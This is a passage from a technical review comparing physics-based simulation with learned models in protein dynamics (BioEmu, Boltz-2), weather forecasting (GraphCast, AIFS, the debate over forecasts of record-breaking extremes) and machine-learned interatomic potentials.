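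Zha and colleagues found the same bias in the PDB and in AlphaFold's predictions, and suggest that it remained from the first stage of training. Lewis and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with cryptic pockets, where BioEmu found 86% of the bound shapes but only 56% of the unbound ones. Laboratories often publish many structures of a protein with different drugs attached and only one or two without, so the number of published structures is a poor measure of how often a protein takes each shape. Later training on simulations did not fully correct for this.

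Experimental data can correct some individual mistakes. In *Seek and You Shall Fold*, Sellam, Bojan and colleagues (2025) found two peptides (short chains of amino acids) that BioEmu folded incorrectly. They recovered the right folds by selecting and varying BioEmu's samples to match distances measured by nuclear magnetic resonance.

### BioEmu2

The second version, *BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, November 2026), extends the method from single proteins to combinations of proteins, DNA, RNA, drugs and ions, and represents every atom except hydrogen. The network has three modes. It can predict a single structure, as AlphaFold does, about as accurately as the best openly available models in the comparison, which left out AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2. It can sample shapes at equilibrium, as the first BioEmu does. It can also take a starting shape and a time interval, and generate a shape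 the system might have reached by then.

In equilibrium mode, BioEmu2's free-energy error was between 0.7 and 1.2 kcal/mol, which puts a ratio of populations off by a factor of roughly 3 to 7. This error covers only the states that BioEmu2 found. For single proteins and pairs of proteins, it found about half as many of the simulation's states as an equally large sample of simulation snapshots would contain. For a protein with a small molecule, it found slightly more than such a sample would. The first BioEmu still does better on single proteins. Gastegger and colleagues think this is because they trained it on measured stabilities, which they have not yet done with BioEmu2.

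The third mode is the newest. The researchers trained it on pairs of snapshots from the same simulation, separated by a known interval τ, so that it learned to draw from

p(x(t + τ) | x(t)),

the distribution of later shapes given the present one. A step can be as long as 5 microseconds, equal to 2.5 billion ordinary steps of 2 femtoseconds. Repeated steps produce a trajectory. This brings BioEmu2 closer to an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense than a model that only generates separate shapes, because each state leads to the next. But the match is only statistical, and the state omits the surrounding water and the atoms' velocities.

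In one demonstration, the team placed a disordered protein fragment called PUMA beside its partner, MCL-1, and ran 500 trajectories of 6.5 milliseconds each. In 78% of them, the fragment folded and bound in the right place, usually after forming a helix in a wrong position. The runs total more than three seconds of molecular time. At the first Anton's speed of about 100 days per millisecond, they would have taken one machine nearly 900 years.

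The timing of these events is much less certain. Nearly all the training simulations of motion lasted a microsecond or less, so they contained very little of the slow processes the network was now predicting. In a comparison over 100 nanoseconds, the network's motions matched simulation for most of the 78 systems and were usually too fast in the rest. For slower processes such as binding and folding, Gastegger and colleagues advise treating the predictions as "qualitative hypotheses".

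### Calculating how tightly a drug binds

Drug designers often need to know which of several similar molecules binds most tightly to a protein. A difference of 1.4 kcal/mol in binding free energy corresponds to about a tenfold difference in binding strength. The most accurate calculations use molecular dynamics. In free-energy perturbation (FEP), the program gradually turns drug A into drug B by mixing their energy formulas:

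U_λ = (1 − λ)U_A + λU_B,

with λ rising from 0 to 1 in small stages. At each stage, it simulates the system and estimates the free-energy change to the next stage as

ΔF = −kT ln ⟨exp(−(U_next − U_now) / kT)⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average over the shapes in the current simulation. The program does this once with the drug in the protein and once with the drug in water. The difference between the two totals shows how much more tightly B binds than A. No real molecule changes in this way, but free energy depends only on the start and end points. Absolute free-energy calculations, a related method, make the drug disappear instead of turning it into another.

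*Boltz-2* (Passaro, Corso and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns from past measurements to predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. One network predicts the structure of the protein and drug together, and a second estimates binding strength from its output. Much of the training data for binding came from about 1.2 million published measurements on 600,000 compounds. On four well-studied proteins, the model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with experiment, close to that of the best free-energy calculations, and it ran more than 1,000 times faster.

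The team had removed proteins from the binding data if their sequences were at least 90% identical to one in the test, which still allowed fairly close relatives. The results were weaker on eight unpublished sets of measurements from the drug company Recursion, where the correlation exceeded 0.55 on three sets and was poor on the other five. Passaro and colleagues point out that FEP's accuracy also varies widely between types of protein.

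### Independent tests of Boltz-2

Outside tests have mostly found Boltz-2 to be a filter that takes little compute but is less accurate than a careful simulation. *Evaluating molecular docking for binding affinity predictions* compares methods on the same four proteins. On average, absolute free-energy calculations explained 56% of the variation in binding, and Boltz-2 explained 38%. Docking, a much older method that fits a drug into a rigid pocket and scores the fit, explained 43% after careful tuning. The tuning may overstate docking's accuracy, but it also makes docking a stronger baseline than default settings would.

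Boltz-2 did badly on molecular glues, drugs that make two proteins stick together. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes a test in which Boltz-2's predictions had zero or negative correlation with experiment for four of six targets. FEP did better, but cost $28 to $128 per compound, compared with 6 cents for Boltz-2. Boltz-2 did better on 32 known compounds aimed at the cancer protein c-MET. *ToolMol* (2026) found that Boltz-2 agreed with absolute free-energy calculations more closely than docking did (r² of 0.42 versus 0.09).

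In *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, with 38,482 compounds and two proteins. They checked Boltz-2 against their own simulation method, ESMACS, which averages many short runs and is more approximate than FEP. Boltz-2's predictions correlated with the ESMACS results at 0.24 for a coronavirus protein and 0.45 for tankyrase 2, a cancer target. Among the 100 compounds that Boltz-2 ranked highest for each protein, the correlation disappeared. Wan and colleagues conclude that Boltz-2 can't replace physics-based methods for choosing between promising drugs.

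Their comparison with laboratory data complicates that conclusion. For more than 1,000 compounds with measured binding to tankyrase 2, Boltz-2 had a correlation of 0.77 with experiment and ESMACS only 0.23. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to inconsistent measurements, which for one compound differed by 5.1 kcal/mol between laboratories. But inconsistent data should lower the correlations of both methods. Their other suggestion, that Boltz-2 had learned from similar compounds, is more convincing. Its correlation was about as high for compounds published after its training data ended, but these closely resembled earlier ones. The 38,482 compounds were mostly new designs and far more varied. Few if any had been measured, so nobody yet knows which method is right when the two disagree about them.

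A model can also score well on these benchmarks with much less information. *STORM* (2026) presents a model that receives no three-dimensional structure, yet does about as well as Boltz-2 on three sets of binding data. In a control experiment on one of these sets, a component that received no information about the protein had a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.58 for a fuller combination of models. Much of the score can therefore come from learning which kinds of molecule tend to bind strongly, whatever the protein.

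### Physics tests of structure models

To test whether AlphaFold 3 and similar models have learned why a drug binds, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025, *Nature Communications*) altered an enzyme's binding pocket to remove the reason the molecule ATP binds there. In one version, they replaced the residues around ATP with glycine, which is too small to make most of the original contacts. In another, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the space. The models still tended to put ATP in the old place.

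In *Assessing Boltz-2 Performance for the Binding Classification of Docking Hits*, Bret, Sindt and Rognan (2026) found something similar for binding strength. Boltz-2 classified compounds as active or inactive in the same way after key mutations in the binding site, and in some cases even after they substituted a different protein. Chakravarty and colleagues cite further work in which AlphaFold 3's structures hardly changed after extensive mutation of the sequence.

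The Runs N' Poses benchmark tests the same weakness without altering any proteins. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) collected structures of proteins bound to small molecules that were released after the models' training cutoff, and sorted them by how closely the molecule and its pocket resembled a training example. The models placed familiar molecules well, but their accuracy fell sharply as the resemblance decreased. BioEmu2 performs about as well on this benchmark as other strong models. A force field can also be wrong about an unfamiliar molecule, but a simulation at least recalculates the forces when a residue changes.

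Some evidence suggests that these models do learn physics. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* mentions an evaluator who found that Boltz-2 did not repeat an error in its training data and took this as a sign that it had learned some physics. In BioEmu2's simulations of adenylate kinase, the enzyme closed within 50 microseconds in about 40% of 50 trajectories when its partner molecules were present, and in none without them. This is the correct physical response, but the PDB contains structures of the enzyme both with and without its partners, so the network may have learned the association from them.

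### What the learned models inherit

BioEmu can replace many simulations, but it learned about protein motion mostly from simulations, which contain force-field errors. BioEmu2's equilibrium mode learned from runs with Amber-family force fields, and its developers judge it by how closely it matches such runs. A perfect score would therefore mean that it had also copied Amber's errors. Networks in chemistry similarly depend on quantum-mechanical calculations to learn the forces between atoms.

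These mistakes can be large. Lewis and colleagues simulated complexin II, a flexible protein involved in signalling between nerve cells, with two versions of Amber. One version produced a rigid, compact shape, and the other tended to break up helices that experiments had found. Both runs were probably too short to settle, but they already differed qualitatively. BioEmu's samples were flexible and kept the known helices. For folded proteins, BioEmu's average errors are about as large as the usual differences between force fields, so copying one force field more faithfully would not necessarily bring the model closer to the real protein.

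Lewis and colleagues expect molecular dynamics to serve increasingly as a source of training data and a check on results, rather than to be made obsolete by BioEmu. Simulation also remains necessary outside the range of the training data. The first BioEmu covers single proteins at 300 K, without membranes or drugs, whereas a simulation can already include a membrane or a different temperature.

Training on measurements is the main way for a learned model to become more accurate than the simulations behind it. BioEmu did this for one property by training on measured stabilities, which reduced its average error on test proteins to below 0.9 kcal/mol relative to experiment. Fitting a network to such data is much easier than fitting a force field, which requires simulating folding and unfolding again after each adjustment. But the 500,000 measurements came from variants of only 361 small natural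 and designed proteins, and no comparable collection exists for the shapes of large complexes or how fast those shapes change.

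## Weather forecasting: atmospheric equations and learned models

Forecasters can check every weather forecast within days, whereas a prediction about how a protein moves may go untested in a laboratory for years. They have also kept scores of their forecasts for decades. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now runs simulation and learned models side by side. Its physics model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), has long been the standard that other forecasters try to beat.

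### A forecast from equations

A physics forecast divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity of each cell. The wind changes according to Newton's second law, written for a fluid:

Du/Dt = −(1/ρ)∇p − 2Ω × u + g + F.

Here u is the wind velocity, D/Dt is the rate of change following the moving air, ρ is the air's density, p is the pressure, Ω is the Earth's rotation, g is gravity and F is friction. The first term on the right describes the push on air from high pressure towards low, and the second describes how the Earth's rotation turns moving air sideways. Further equations conserve mass, energy and water. The program computes the changes over a few minutes, updates every cell and repeats, much as it would for an orbit.

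The IFS uses points about 9 km apart and 137 vertical levels (Kocsis and Baran, 2026, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*). To cover the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, it needs more than 6 million columns of air, or nearly 900 million cells. Each cell is still too large to show a single rising plume of air or the turbulence near the ground, so the tuned formulas for such processes work from the cell's averages. A simple formula for clouds might assume no cloud below 80% relative humidity, a threshold someone has to choose, and increase the cover from there until it is complete at 100%. These formulas matter because the atmosphere lacks scale separation, so errors in small clouds eventually affect large storms.

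Because the atmosphere is chaotic, forecasting centres have run ensembles since 1992, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 15 of 50 forecasts produce rain, the chance of rain is roughly 30%. The IFS ensemble has 51 forecasts and runs up to 15 days ahead.

### Data assimilation and ERA5

Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites observe only part of the atmosphere, and they make errors. Data assimilation estimates the complete starting state by combining their observations with a short forecast made a few hours earlier. Suppose that forecast gives 20°C for a town, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 22°C, with a typical error of 2 degrees. Weighting each value by one over its squared error gives

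(20/1² + 22/2²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 20.4°C.

For the whole atmosphere, the program searches for the state x that minimises

J(x) = (x − x_b)ᵀB⁻¹(x − x_b) + (y − H(x))ᵀR⁻¹(y − H(x)),

where x_b is the earlier forecast and y contains the observations. H calculates what the instruments would have measured if x were the true state, which is necessary because satellites measure radiation and not temperature or wind. B and R describe the expected errors of the forecast and the observations. Because B includes how errors in different places are related, a reading in one town also corrects the estimate for its neighbours. The resulting state is called an analysis.

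A reanalysis applies one fixed version of this procedure to decades of old observations. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, reconstructs the past global atmosphere on a grid of about 30 km. Most learned weather models train on ERA5 data from 1979 onwards. AlphaFold similarly trained on the Protein Data Bank, but in ERA5 a physics model has filled in the values that instruments did not measure.

### Learning to step forward

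GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, so 40 steps make a ten-day forecast. Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet work similarly. Unlike AlphaFold, these networks predict how a system changes over time, but they don't calculate what happens within each step. If a cloud forms and disappears between two steps, the network doesn't simulate it and has to learn the usual effect of such clouds from the data.

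GraphCast's training reduced the squared difference between its forecasts and ERA5. This has a side effect. If the outcome Y is uncertain and the network predicts a single number c, its expected squared error is

E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)²,

which is smallest when c equals the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm has an even chance of bringing winds of 30 metres per second to a town or of passing by and leaving winds of 10. A prediction of 20 has an expected squared error of 100, whereas a prediction of 30 or of 10 has one of 200. Training therefore favours 20, which is the one wind speed that won't occur. Across a map, the same averaging blurs a storm whose position is uncertain into a wide area of moderate wind.

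Learned ensembles avoid this by training on a score for the whole range of outcomes. A common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where y is what happened and X and X′ are members drawn at random from the ensemble. The first term penalises members for being far from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. Lower scores are better. In the storm example, an ensemble with half its members at 30 and half at 10 scores 5 whichever outcome occurs. An ensemble with every member at 20 scores 10, and so on average does one with every member at 30.

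GenCast, which DeepMind introduced in December 2024, produces its ensemble by diffusion, as BioEmu does for protein shapes. DeepMind's later design, FGN, trains on the CRPS and creates different ensemble members by randomly perturbing the network. Alet, Andersson and colleagues report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) that FGN runs eight times faster than the diffusion approach because it needs only one pass through the network per step. The public forecasts based on FGN are called WeatherNext 2.

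### ECMWF's two forecasting systems

ECMWF launched its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that the AIFS beats the physics-based IFS for most variables, near the surface and higher up, with errors typically 5 to 15% lower in the medium range. For rain, the gain is half a day to a day, so an AIFS forecast for day five is about as good as an IFS forecast for day four or four and a half. The IFS was a strong baseline because an upgrade in November 2024 had brought the largest single improvement in its upper-air ensemble scores since 2011. For tropical cyclones, the AIFS has much smaller position errors than the IFS but generally larger intensity errors, because its storms are too weak.

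According to Kocsis and Baran, the AIFS runs ten times as fast as the IFS and uses about a thousandth of the energy. Part of the saving comes from its coarser grid, which has points about 30 km apart, 13 levels, and roughly a hundredth as many cells. A physics model on that grid would also need far less computation, but it would probably be less accurate than the full IFS, which the AIFS already beats for most variables. The comparison is therefore close to one at equal accuracy, which a fair estimate of the savings requires. The training data took little extra work, since ECMWF had already produced ERA5 for other purposes. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* still calls the IFS indispensable for fine detail and for interactions between the atmosphere and the rest of the Earth system.

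That fine detail may explain the AIFS's weaker results at individual weather stations. Kocsis and Baran compared the two ensembles' wind forecasts with measurements from 9,246 stations between September and November 2025. The raw AIFS forecasts scored about 4% worse on the CRPS than the raw IFS forecasts at every range from one to 15 days. Both did worse than using the station's 50 most recent measurements as the forecast, because a grid cell's average wind can differ consistently from the wind at one mast. Weather services usually correct such errors statistically before issuing a forecast. After one standard correction, the IFS was significantly ahead only up to day four and on day 15, and the two were about equal in the middle of the range.

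Puthiyaveettil, Beck and Ma (2026) reached nearly the opposite result in *Where Is Weather Predictable and Which Models Get It Right?*, using a grid of one degree, or about 100 km. They found the AIFS best for temperature, rain and wind at every range from one to ten days. Three days ahead, it explained 53% more of the variation in daily rainfall than the next-best model. Resolution probably explains why the studies disagree, because averaging over 100 km favours models that predict broad patterns well, while station measurements also reflect local terrain, such as a nearby hill. However, the studies also differ in season and scoring. The AIFS's rainfall forecasts also varied too little at longer ranges, which suggests that some smoothing remains.

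Learned models can now forecast more than two weeks ahead. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) presents an experimental version of AIFS for forecasts up to six weeks ahead. The model moves in steps of 24 hours instead of six, so errors have fewer chances to build up. From week two to week six, its probability forecasts are as good as those of the IFS, and its systematic errors are markedly smaller.

### Why learned cyclones were too weak

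ERA5's 28 km grid can't resolve the narrow ring where a cyclone's winds are strongest, so cyclones in ERA5 are weaker than real ones, and networks trained on it reproduce the error. A cyclone's path depends mostly on winds over a much larger area, which ERA5 represents well.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) found this division in learned ensembles too. FGN forecast position better than the IFS ensemble for about 90% of the 41 cyclones that could be scored in 2025, but its peak winds were too low. Its relation between wind and pressure was much more realistic than its peak winds. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses. The network had learned that deeper storms have stronger winds, though it made most storms too shallow.

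Alet and colleagues largely solved the intensity problem by adding better data. They trained WeatherNext Cyclones, a version of FGN, on 20 terabytes of ECMWF's global data and about 10 megabytes of records from nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its average intensity forecast was more accurate than that of HAFS, a specialised high-resolution physics model from the US weather agency. Its position error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the IFS ensemble. The input grid was still 28 km, so coarse data evidently contain more information about a storm's strength than forecasters had assumed. As with BioEmu's measured stabilities, a small set of observations corrected an error that the model would otherwise have learned from simulation.

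*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model was also the most accurate for hurricane tracks in the first part of the 2026 season. It did better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters can consult all the models.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

A model can have the lowest average error and still fail in the rare conditions that do the most damage. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each land cell and each calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then collected all the cases in 2020 that broke these records, which came to 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave can supply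 many cases because it covers many cells. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third learned model, FuXi, with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast of the IFS, on these cases.

Across all weather in 2020, the learned models were mostly more accurate than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was better at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data. The results for 2018 were similar. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and expected learned ensembles to share it because they train on the same data. In Carbon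 Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics models too quickly.

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the test had compared two different kinds of forecast. GraphCast and its rivals estimate the mean of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme, while HRES simulates a single possible outcome, which can be. They therefore compared ensembles from two learned systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), with the physics-based IFS ensemble, which they tested both raw and after a standard statistical correction. The forecasts were of temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They again defined records as values above the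 ERA5 maximum for 1979 to 2017, and they checked the forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Improvement over raw IFS in predicting records, 3 days ahead | Observed records per record forecast, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS, raw | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| IFS, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
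| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The ranges in the first column cover different forecast lengths. The second column uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if a record occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect value in the third column is 1. The raw IFS ensemble completely missed about four in ten records. In London on 19 July 2022, for instance, the temperature was higher than every IFS member predicted, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier. The statistical correction removed most of these misses, but partly by predicting too many records. The learned ensembles missed about as few records as the corrected ensemble and predicted nearly the right number.

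Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, in a single year, and the IFS ensemble has moved to a finer grid since 2022. Their results also depend heavily on which dataset is treated as the truth. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. When they used ERA5 as the truth, the learned ensembles lost most of their lead, and the IFS predicted records better in some night-time forecasts. The learned systems did better again when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where 50 to 52% of records were hotter than any learned member predicted, against 62 to 63% for the IFS.

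### How much the replies explain

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) adds a second objection. If researchers select days because they turned out extreme, even a perfect forecast of the mean will be too mild on those days. Suppose a day's departure from normal temperature is the sum of a predictable part and a random part, both normally distributed, and the predictable part accounts for 90% of the variance. The best forecast is then the predictable part, which averages 9 degrees above normal on days that turn out 10 degrees above normal, and 13.5 degrees on days that turn out 15 degrees above. The shortfall grows in proportion to the extreme, which is the pattern that Zhang and colleagues took as a sign of a ceiling.

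This calculation also weakens the argument that HRES did better because it forecasts a single possible outcome. An ideal single run equals the predictable part of the weather plus a random error unrelated to the one in the real weather. On days that reach 15 degrees, it would therefore also average 13.5, but with more scatter, so it should do slightly worse than the mean. HRES did better, so it must have had some other advantage. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the IFS ensemble mean in more than 80% of the record cases, whereas an ordinary extra member would be above it about half the time.

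The scoring method may partly explain HRES's advantage on record-breaking weather. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of checking the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis. But they selected the records from ERA5, and the operational analysis was slightly less extreme in those cases, which gave HRES an easier target. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid, scoring every model against the same data. Two days ahead, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when they were scored against the operational analysis. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset. Zhang and colleagues had also run a version of their test that scored every model against the operational analysis and included a GraphCast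 model fine-tuned on it, and HRES still did best. Scoring therefore explains part of HRES's advantage on temperature, but the learned models' weakness on wind looks more genuine.

Van Velthoven and colleagues then tested four learned ensembles on weather records set in 2022, using a 1.5-degree grid and ERA5 as the main reference. They scored the forecasts with a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the old record. Two days ahead, all four beat the IFS ensemble, by 18 to 34% for heat and 34 to 41% for cold. By day ten, their leads had shrunk to between 2 and 10% for heat and between 9 and 17% for cold. Three of the four also beat the IFS ensemble on wind at two days, by 16 to 19%, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. By day ten, two of those three had lost their lead for the most extreme winds.

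A better score here doesn't always mean a better forecast of the records themselves. For heat at two days, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record occurred and the IFS had given too much probability to one. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it is weaker evidence of extrapolation than predicting the record. The results for cold far beyond the old record are more convincing because all four learned ensembles also did better on the events that happened, although there were only 203 of them.

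Together, the two replies refute the broad claim that learned models can't forecast beyond local records, at least for temperature. They provide less evidence about wind and none about record rainfall.

### Storms and climates outside the training data

A local record may not be new to a model trained on the whole globe, since a temperature that has never occurred in London may be ordinary in Madrid. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test by removing strong tropical cyclones from the training data. They trained one version of FourCastNet on ERA5 without any sample in which pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly meant removing cyclones of Category 3 and above. For another version, they removed the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms.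 They tested both on 20 Category 5 cyclones, whose central pressure in ERA5 falls below 970 hPa.

The version trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, with some bias towards weak storms. The version trained without them forecast ordinary weather just as accurately, but the pressure in its cyclones barely fell below 980 hPa. When it started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Its training data still included powerful storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help, probably because they get their energy in a different way.

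Strong cyclones from other oceans did help. When Sun and colleagues removed them from the training data only for the western Pacific, the model still forecast strong storms there, and for 3 of the 13 test cyclones it did about as well as the fully trained version. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well, perhaps because it had learned from similar storms in other regions. Models therefore seem to need examples of the same kind of event, but not from the same region. Sun and colleagues tested only one older model, which produces single forecasts, but they expect other models to behave the same way because those models learn similarly.

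FourCastNet's storms also broke a balance of forces found in real cyclones. Above the lowest layer of air, the pressure force towards the centre nearly balances the outward forces on the rotating wind. ERA5's storms keep this balance, but FourCastNet's did not within about 200 km of the centre, even when the model had trained on strong storms. It could thus forecast pressure fairly well without reproducing a storm's internal dynamics, whereas a brain emulation would have to reproduce the internal dynamics of the brain.

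A warmer climate is a different test because it changes the background conditions for all weather. Sun and colleagues cite work by Rackow and others that found learned models' short-range forecasts fairly robust to climate change. Such a forecast starts from the real, already warmer atmosphere and covers only a few days of change, whereas a climate simulation runs for decades and must maintain the right energy balance by itself.

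NeuralGCM, the hybrid model, attempts both, with a network in place of the usual formulas for clouds and other small processes. In *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (2024), Kochkov and colleagues found that it could track the climate of recent decades when given sea temperatures, but that it did not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. Although the equations of motion hold in any climate, they could not make up for the network having been trained only on data from the recent one.

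### Starting conditions and forecasts from observations

Even the best learned forecasting models still depend on physics, both for training and for starting conditions. They train on ERA5 or on ECMWF's operational analyses, both of which come from versions of the IFS, and nearly all start each forecast from such an analysis. WeatherNext Cyclones, for example, can't issue a forecast until about six and a half hours after the observation time, because it needs the output of ECMWF's data assimilation. The AIFS also depends on the IFS for its starting state.

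This dependence may also limit accuracy. In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues point out that data assimilation uses only part of the information in satellite measurements, so a network trained on reanalysis misses the rest. Their model at ECMWF, GraphDOP, uses neither reanalysis nor a physics model. It takes 12 hours of raw observations from satellites, weather stations, balloons and other instruments, and predicts what the instruments will measure over the next 12 hours. It then feeds these predictions back in to forecast further ahead. It can also predict measurements for places that have no instruments, which produces an ordinary weather map.

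In a test on June 2022 over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, GraphDOP's early forecasts of temperature near the ground had a typical error of 1.8 degrees, compared with 2.4 for the IFS run at the same resolution. GraphDOP stayed more accurate until about day four for temperature and day ten for wind near the ground. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the IFS was better. These IFS runs used a much coarser grid than the operational system's 9 km, so they are a weaker baseline. GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter, possibly because its training data lacked observations of snow. Because it trains on squared error, its forecasts should blur with time, as GraphCast's do.

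## Quantum chemistry: learned forces inside a simulation

Learned weather models such as GraphCast replace the whole forecast calculation, but chemists usually use a neural network only to calculate the forces on atoms. Their programs still place the atoms at known positions and move them about a femtosecond at a time.

Those forces depend on the electrons. Even the lightest nucleus weighs more than 1,800 times as much as an electron, so the electrons adjust almost instantly when the nuclei move. Chemists can therefore treat a molecule's energy as a function of the positions of its nuclei alone, which is a case of scale separation. Most of the computation goes into calculating that energy accurately.

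### Three levels of approximation

The Schrödinger equation describes the electrons exactly. Its solution, the wavefunction, has a value for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, the wavefunction has 10³ values for one electron and 10³⁰ for ten. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of electrons.

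Density functional theory (DFT) works with the electron density ρ, which has one value at each point in space however many electrons there are. It writes the energy as

E[ρ] = T[ρ] + V[ρ] + E_xc[ρ].

T is the kinetic energy the electrons would have if they didn't interact, and V is the ordinary electrical energy. The exchange-correlation functional, E_xc, covers the remaining quantum effects. The theory is exact in principle, but nobody knows the exact form of E_xc, so chemists choose among hundreds of approximations. The program guesses a density, calculates how electrons would arrange themselves in the resulting field, and repeats until the density stops changing.

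The classical force fields used for proteins leave out the electrons. They are fast, but most can't describe bonds breaking or forming.

The computing time for standard DFT grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms, while the time for a force field can grow in proportion to that number. If a DFT calculation on 100 atoms takes an hour, one on 200 atoms takes 2³ = 8 hours, whereas the force field's time only doubles. With 1,000 atoms, DFT takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, for a single arrangement of the atoms, and a nanosecond of simulation needs about a million arrangements. For the standard form of CCSD(T), a wavefunction method that chemists often use as a reference, the time grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the molecule multiplies the time by 128.

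### How a learned potential works

A learned interatomic potential is a network that predicts the DFT energy from the positions of the atoms. *Neural Network Potentials for Chemistry* (2022) traces the idea to the 1990s, when networks could handle only a few moving parts. In 2007, Jörg Behler and Michele Parrinello made larger systems possible by writing the total energy as a sum over atoms,

E = Σ Eᵢ,

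where a network predicts each Eᵢ from the atom's local surroundings. Atoms of the same element share a network, so a model trained on small systems can run on large ones, and its cost grows linearly.

Behler and Parrinello described the surroundings with symmetry functions, such as

Gᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−η(rᵢⱼ − r_s)²) f(rᵢⱼ).

Here rᵢⱼ is the distance from atom i to its neighbour j, η and r_s are chosen constants, and f falls smoothly to zero at a cutoff distance. The function roughly counts the neighbours near distance r_s, and other functions account for angles. Its value stays the same when the molecule rotates or two identical atoms swap places, as the energy should. Most newer networks instead pass learned information between neighbouring atoms over several rounds.

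As with a force field, the slope of the energy gives the forces. If moving an atom 0.01 Å to the right raises the predicted energy by 0.02 kcal/mol, the force is 2 kcal/mol per ångström to the left. Training adjusts the network until its energies and forces match DFT's. A single DFT calculation on 50 atoms provides one energy and 150 force components to train on. Some networks predict forces directly, which is faster. *Accuracy and Efficiency Benchmarks of Pretrained Machine Learning Potentials for Molecular Simulations* (Eastman, Pretti and Markland, 2026) excluded these networks from its comparison because such forces may not conserve energy.

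Behler and Parrinello tested their method on silicon. According to *An Ontology for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), their training data covered the ordinary crystal, high-pressure forms and the liquid. They ran simulations with the fitted network, recalculated representative snapshots with DFT, and added those the network predicted poorly to the training data. Researchers still use versions of this loop.

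### OMol25, UMA and their successors

For years, most potentials covered one material or a narrow family of molecules. In 2025, Meta released data and models meant to cover most of chemistry. The molecular dataset, OMol25, contains more than 140 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms and includes 83 elements. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi et al., 2025) reports that the calculations took 6.6 billion CPU core-hours, or roughly 45 each. Nearly all of them ran on Meta servers that would otherwise have been idle.

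Meta's UMA models are trained on nearly 500 million structures from OMol25 and four other datasets, which cover inorganic materials, catalysts, molecular crystals and porous materials for capturing carbon dioxide. *Zatom-2* (2026) puts the inorganic set, OMat24, at about 118 million DFT calculations. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training took on the order of 10²² operations. Generating the data took much more computation. OMol25 alone required about 2 × 10²³ operations, assuming each processor core did ten billion a second.

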